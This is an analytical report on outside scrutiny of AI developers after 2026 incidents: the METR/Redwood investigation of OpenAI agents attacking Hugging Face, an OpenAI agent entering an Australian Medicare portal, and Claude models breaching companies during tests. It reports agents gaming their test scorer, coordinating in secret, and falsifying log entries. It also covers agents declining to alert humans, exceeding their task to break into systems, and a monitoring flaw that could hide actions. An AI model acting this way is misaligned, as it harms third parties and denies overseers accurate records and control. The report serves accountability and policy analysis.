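The investigators wrote in their second draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI had earlier set aside their request for broader data because collecting it would take too long. After the second draft, it ran a simple search much like the one they had proposed and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged collection, so the share of messages from agents missing from it is probably below 5 percent. Allowing for gaps in many of the transcripts, Greenblatt estimates that the records cover a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

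This was a good way to check a company's choice of evidence, and it worked because the investigators could sample from the whole message board. Their freedom to publish the shortfall probably helped too, since a report saying that most of the evidence was missing would have been of little use to OpenAI.

The investigators had six days, too little time to read the board's 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and checked parts of its work by hand. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk called it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators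 saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. Figures that rest on its judgement, such as how many agents had a given motive, are therefore rougher than counts of messages.

### Why the agents attacked, and how they organised

In July OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to their test, according to The Decoder. The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their answers would be checked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way.

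They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI was not checking transcripts, so the agents could have handed in the answers they had and passed.

GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or past attempts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's first account therefore seems incomplete rather than wrong. The gap matters for prevention because a company can remove the reason to steal answers by not storing them where agents might find them, but this does much less to deter agents that already have the answers and want to make their cheating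 look legitimate.

Some of the blame lies with the test rather than the models. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way, and an agent given an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat. The investigators looked into this at OpenAI's request, and it was the only one of their seven questions that did not come from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations.

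The larger surprise was that the agents coordinated. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and they were supposed to work in isolation. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. An agent with a large budget took over notes from an earlier agent with the same task and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, including a veto right. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

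Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents that were about to run out of budget and pressed them to volunteer. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run, though the group never found a general way to fool the scorer. Tests of single agents could easily have missed this.

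The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. That belief may have come from confusing agents with models. OpenAI had said in July that two models were involved, but a company can run thousands of agents from one model at once, so the number of models is a poor measure of an attack's size.

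The agents' reasoning also shows that they did little to restrain or report one another. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, but such objections rarely changed what the group did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

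### What the terms left out

The investigation formally covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. In practice it covered about a week, because nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one earlier transcript. OpenAI says it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal server that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not check whether a model had gained that access before 26 June.

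The investigation's terms excluded the question of why OpenAI did not stop the agents' messages after its staff noticed them in May. They also excluded what happened after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, used material that earlier agents had left behind to create a new administrator credential.

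The limits leave a clear division between what the public knows from the investigation and what it doesn't:

| Subject | What the investigation established | What it left unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motives | Most agents wanted information about the scorer and knew the attack was outside their task | How training produced this behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances |
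| Coordination | About 1,200 agents used the main board, and a few coordinators directed much of the work | Whether agents used the board to attack targets unrelated to Hugging Face |
| Concealment | At least 96 transcripts contain false entries, all apparently small tests | Whether subtler falsification escaped notice, and what agents did with the access they gained after 13 July |
| The research model | It accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved | Some details of its training and use, which OpenAI redacted, and whether it generated training data for other models |
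| OpenAI's conduct | Dates on which it paused and restarted the tests, mostly from its own statements | Whether its safeguards, detection and response were adequate |

The false entries complicate OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The investigators found no agent that had succeeded in editing past entries, but in those 96 transcripts, agents had made a new entry show a command or result that differed from what really happened. These entries could have misled someone reading the log.

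The investigators also could not experiment on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. One OpenAI researcher told them that agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions so readily. The terms of the investigation also did not cover whether this was the reason.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the longer period, and the company hired outside advisers to check parts of it. One of them, the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done inside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. CrowdStrike therefore examined some of what METR and Redwood could not, but its findings reached the public through OpenAI's report. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication and did not verify its claims.

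OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but the investigators could describe these terms and say whether any important redaction had gone unexplained. They say none had. The private version of their report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Readers can therefore judge fairly well which conclusions the evidence supports, but they can't always check the evidence itself.

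### Other forms of access

METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's monitoring at the time, in a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This partly fills the gap on safeguards, because the researchers tested the system as it stood on and before 21 July. But the published findings describe how agents could have evaded monitoring and don't explain how OpenAI's monitoring performed during the breach.

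The terms for publication were stricter than those for the investigation. The public received a broad summary rather than the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Ordinary testing before a release can come with even tighter control. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR received the final model and a version with fewer restrictions, along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did at least warn readers about the approval in a note on independence at the top of the account.

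METR has publicly reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports to assess whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. David Rein also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring by looking for ways around the safeguards. He had substantial access to the relevant systems, and Anthropic's staff answered his questions. METR said that Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses he found and that none severely undermined the company's main claims.

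In each of these arrangements the developer agreed to let the examiner in, and could have refused:

| Examination | What the examiner could see | Time | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood on the breach | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board, and nine researchers | Six days on site | A long report with redactions, and an account of the terms |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Three weeks | A broad summary |
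| METR on Anthropic's monitoring | Part of the monitoring and security systems, with help from staff | Three weeks | A public account of the exercise |
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | Selected sections of each report | Reviews came out 7 to 14 weeks after the reports | Public reviews |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, within agreed limits | Four months | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality |

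Illinois will require yearly outside audits starting in 2028, while California's SB 53 requires none. METR expects the Illinois audits to be procedural. Such an audit could still answer a question the breach investigation left open, such as whether OpenAI followed its own rules when it restarted cyber testing on 7 July. But the auditor would not need to read the agents' reasoning, and so might never learn why they attacked.

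The European Commission is in a stronger position than any of these examiners, because it can demand access to a model and choose independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, and the developer cannot simply decline.

### How far the September pledges have gone

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

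Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives the evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. It presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz seems right that the evaluators have less access than employees. An employee who finds something odd can often ask another team or open another set of records, while an evaluator with limited access may first have to negotiate.

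The agreements still go well beyond earlier tests, such as Apollo's three-day test of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. The team will look at training, testing and internal use, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

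Apollo's publication terms are also better than those of the summer's monitoring exercise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

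The other agreements differ a good deal. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will publish some findings but mainly give them to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement resembles contract work. It may well make models safer, but it gives the public less evidence.

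By December 2026, OpenAI had partly carried out its pledge, and its evaluators had only just begun work. If Apollo's four months started with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. It is less clear how far Anthropic has carried out its pledge. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report were useful outside checks, but reviewing a report is different from working inside the company.

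### Which gaps an examiner can close

This kind of access is most useful for examining how a company uses its models internally, where the least information is public. An examiner with this access can compare the summary the company sends to California with the company's monitoring records and ask why an event is missing. Apollo plans to test the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, a claim that no state filing requires anyone outside the company to check.

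An examiner can also follow a model as it changes. METR's assessment at OpenAI allows it to sample relevant checkpoints from a single training run, so it may see behaviour appear or fade between public reports. An examiner can do this only while present. Most arrangements so far have lasted days or weeks, and a company can resume training the day after the examiner leaves.

Embedded evaluators could also usefully look for undisclosed incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. An embedded evaluator could check whether a log is complete by sampling records at random and looking for incidents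 that staff had left out, much as the breach investigators traced random messages.

Inside access helps much less with derivatives that other people run. An examiner at OpenAI could study how the company trained gpt-oss but would find no record there of what others did with their downloaded copies.

Examiners can also overlook behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. The breach investigators wanted to know whether agents had hidden their actions, yet their early searches for deception missed the false entries in the transcripts. They found the entries while following up one of those searches. On their third visit they added a search designed for tampering, but it missed cases they already knew about. A longer stay gives examiners more time for such follow-up, though they may still not think to look for the right thing.

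### Security, cost and independence

Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. During the summer's monitoring exercise, the researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. Such rules can reduce the risk, but they protect files better than they protect ideas, because a researcher who later joins a competitor will remember some of what he saw. A waiting period before such a move would help, though it might also deter good researchers from evaluation work.

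Keeping the details of a weakness from attackers also makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that the company has fixed it. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when The Straits Times reported the claim. A right to repeat the test would let them confirm the fixes without publishing the method. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitoring, which could serve this purpose.

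The direct cost looks manageable for a large developer. The breach investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, less than 0.1 percent of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which most of SB 53's duties begin. Finding skilled people is harder than finding the money. METR was involved in most of the examinations described here, and each one also takes time from the company's own engineers. OpenAI's staff had to find data and answer questions while still investigating the breach themselves. Auditing every large developer yearly would require many more qualified examiners or much shallower examinations.

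Independence is harder to secure. The Indian Express objects that OpenAI dictated the investigation's terms. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had invited the researchers in. That is true, but an examiner who depends on invitations has a reason to be tactful. Greenblatt and his colleagues took no payment from OpenAI apart from the credits, but they knew that their report might discourage companies from admitting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

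Commercial ties can add to the pressure. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire refused. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an evaluator has a conflict of interest if the company it examines might buy it.

A law could let outside investigators examine an AI company without its invitation. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine after a crash and publishes its findings without the airline's approval. A similar body for AI could have asked why OpenAI did not act on the warnings in May. But companies might respond by keeping fewer records or having lawyers answer every question, and the METR and Redwood investigators say they learned a lot from OpenAI researchers who spoke openly. Legislators could preserve some of that cooperation by leaving minor incidents to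 voluntary reviews and requiring independent investigations only after serious ones. In the required investigations, the investigator would set the dates and questions.

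## Affected third parties, employees and physical traces: the Medicare portal breach

An outside examiner needs a developer's permission to read its records, but organisations that AI agents break into, the developer's own employees, and researchers who track chips and electricity can come across evidence without asking permission. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The agency that runs the portal did not notice, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later.

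### From a research question to a government server

During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had given the agent the harmless task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages, explains that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. On 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia, it then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

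The portal holds only aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the agent examined source code and accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records. The company's models also accessed systems at the Institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

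OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of old runs. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach by the American date, or 83 by the Australian date. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

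The email was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to them, but later said that the agent had accessed some. Between those two statements, on 18 September, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated that there was no evidence of such access. Services Australia was still checking its own logs that day, so the briefing probably relied at least partly on OpenAI's first account.

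### The hearing of 6 October

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed Services Australia. He also called it "not super-sophisticated". Services Australia missed this fairly simple intrusion for 12 weeks, even though its security centre operates around the clock.

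Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and that it would now give notice even with partial information. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had met Australia's Deputy Prime Minister in early September without mentioning the breach. Kwon told the committee that Altman did not know about it then, although others in the company did. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, both companies acknowledged that they decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities, and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify them.

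California's SB 53 would probably not have required an earlier notice. Nobody died or was hurt, and breaking into an Australian server does not in itself involve deceiving OpenAI, so the breach appears to fit none of the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Even if the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would only have had to send a confidential report to Cal OES. The law allows the state to pass such reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention victims or foreign governments. The EU Code has a lower threshold for cybersecurity breaches, but this model was experimental and unreleased, so the AI Act's exclusion for models in development probably applied.

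A broader definition of an incident would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a report would have been due on 27 August under California's 15-day deadline and on 15 August under New York's 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would have started to run during the first 55 days, about two-thirds of the delay, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach, and shortening that period requires monitoring.

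KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's statement that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is a single case, described by the company, but 48 hours is a large improvement on the earlier 84 days.

### How long other breaches took to surface

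Anthropic started looking for similar cases after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises run by Irregular, an outside testing company. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Neither company knew this until late July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

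In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic found the breaches on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

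The first search missed a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic found it in August, after gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticing a set that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as severe.

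Meta disclosed its own incidents on 5 August. In September, Google confirmed incidents from May involving its Gemini models. The same month, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case from May in which agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local.

| Case, all in 2026 | Date of event | Public disclosure | Delay | Who brought it to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
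| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days from the first intrusion; 10 days for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days | Australia's Prime Minister, after OpenAI's email |
| German website (OpenAI) | May | September | More than 3 months | Reuters |
| Three breaches (Anthropic) | Earliest in April | 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
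| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | January | 9 September | More than 7 months | Anthropic |
| Meta's incidents | Before 5 August | 5 August | No event date to count from | Meta |
| Gemini incidents (Google) | May | September | More than 3 months | Google confirmed them |

Several of these discoveries can be traced to Hugging Face's security team detecting the July attack, which eventually prompted the reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Hugging Face had missed that intrusion, as Services Australia missed its own, the two companies might have started looking much later.

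The table omits events that nobody has detected, or that the people who detected them have kept private. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, far more than the table lists. The table also makes delays look shorter than they are, because a breach is missing from it until someone finds and discloses it. For example, on 1 August the longest known delay at Anthropic was no more than four months. The January breach was already more than four months old, but nobody had found it yet.

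The number of entries is also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic's fourth case is listed because the company searched again, and a developer that searched less thoroughly could list fewer entries despite having more breaches. Searching is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents. Its review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so earlier events may never come to light this way.

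### What an affected organisation can observe

An affected organisation can use a well-kept log to find out when someone got in, which files they opened and which credentials they took, but rarely which model was responsible or whether the attack came from a criminal or a developer's test. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. The Medicare portal probably held no evidence that the intruder was trying to answer a question about skin medicines.

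Many organisations do not even detect the intrusion. Claude models breached three organisations. Two had not detected the breach when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had put its package, however, has security systems that removed the package after about an hour. That protected other users, but a registry can remove a harmful package without learning that an AI model wrote it.

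The agent's reasoning matters for judging what the model might do next. In two of four runs, Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded that the evaluation included the real company on purpose. It also continued attacking after deciding that the system was probably real, while the research model stopped. A victim might see similar damage in each case, but a regulator could learn a lot about the model's propensities from the difference. Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but the victims do not have the transcripts that contain the evidence for that judgement.

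Victims may also prefer to keep quiet. On 18 September Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer at Services Australia, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. This was understandable while his staff were still fixing the portal, since publicity could have attracted other attackers. But if both the victim and the AI developer have a reason to delay disclosure, the public may not learn about a breach for a long time.

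Affected organisations are most useful as a check on the developer. If a developer's notice includes the times of the intrusion, the network addresses and the files involved, the affected organisation can compare these with its own logs and point out what the notice is missing. The developer should also name the model in the notice and say whether it was in internal use, because the affected organisation can't work that out.

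### Public reports to California

Outsiders can use Cal OES's public portal to reach the state without the developer's help, but most of them lack the information Cal OES asks for. Services Australia could have supplied a date and a description if it had noticed the intrusion. But until OpenAI wrote to the agency, it could not have said why the event might qualify or whether the model was in internal use.

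According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office must review reports from developers and is authorised, but not required, to review those from the public. This discretion is sensible, because a public form is likely to attract mistaken and malicious reports. But the yearly report to the Legislature covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it would leave out any public reports the office chose not to review. The law's definition of an incident also probably excludes every case in the table.

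A more useful form would let an organisation report a suspected AI intrusion without having to classify it. The office could then ask the large developers whether any of their models had contacted the affected system at that time. This would take little work because there are only a few companies to ask, and it could have connected OpenAI to Hugging Face without two investigations happening to overlap. But California would need to give the office the power to require an answer.

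### What employees know

Employees can reveal what a developer has found but not disclosed. Between mid-August and 10 September, people at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach while the Australian government did not. Employees may also know that a confidential summary omitted an assessment, or that managers overruled a warning before a release. But they cannot report what nobody in the company has noticed, so they could not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

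SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Protection therefore depends on an employee's job rather than what they know. A safety team member would probably qualify, but an engineer who found agents' messages while repairing a server might not.

The rules also limit what a covered employee can report and to whom. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the Medicare breach in August would have struggled to meet either condition. The protected recipients are the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, and a covered colleague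 with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Services Australia and the press are not included.

California's general labour law fills some of these gaps. It protects employees in any job who give government bodies information about a suspected violation of the law. Unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime, so this law might have protected an employee who reported it. SB 53 mainly adds protection for reporting dangers that may be legal, and it covers relatively few people.

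Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" seems too strong for risk staff, since large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation, but it is fair for contractors. The configuration error behind Anthropic's breaches was in an environment run by Irregular, a testing company, so Irregular's staff might have been the first to notice it. SB 53 would not have protected them because they don't work for a frontier developer.

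New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law is broader than California's AI rule in some ways. It covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors who report violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This applies even if they don't work on risk and the danger isn't catastrophic. In most cases they must first make a good-faith effort to notify the employer, which could alert the managers they are worried about.

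The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, but the directive did not protect reports under the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Employees who report a lawful but dangerous practice have less protection. Someone based in San Francisco may also find it hard to use European protections against an American employer.

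More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, so many are willing to criticise the industry publicly. But signing a letter is much safer than disclosing a particular incident, because an incident report may contain confidential information that only a few people knew.

### Chips, electricity and data centres

Large data centres are difficult to hide. Researchers can estimate their capacity without the developer's cooperation, using satellite images, planning documents, chip purchases and power connections. In September 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the AI computing research institute Epoch AI, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts.

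A rough calculation shows what that capacity means for the reporting laws. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site can run about 473,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the time needed to reach California's threshold is

10^26 ÷ (473,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 530,000 seconds,

or about six days. The EU's threshold would take about 15 hours. A site of this size can therefore train a model covered by the laws in a small part of one quarter, and its owner could use the rest of the time to serve customers, run experiments or train other models.

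The power reading looks much the same in each case and does not show which model is running, whether it is new, or how it behaves. OpenAI was using around 7,000 chips to search its old records. On the same assumption, they would need about 14 megawatts, or 1.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working on a single research question and would have used far less power.

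The company that builds a data centre may not be the one that trains models there. In Australia, developers are planning large data centres where OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power. A government that has to approve such projects can ask who the main user will be and what the site is for. Information Age reports that Australian security agencies want frontier companies to train models in the country, partly to gain "access and influence". A local data centre would give the government some bargaining power, but the government would still need separate rights to inspect models and logs.

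Data on computing power can at least help regulators decide whom to question. From January 2027, New York could compare its register of large developers with lists of the biggest data centres and their tenants. If an unregistered company had enough capacity to pass the threshold within days, the state could ask whether it had trained a frontier model. The state would still rely on the company's answer, but it would not have to wait for the company to identify itself.
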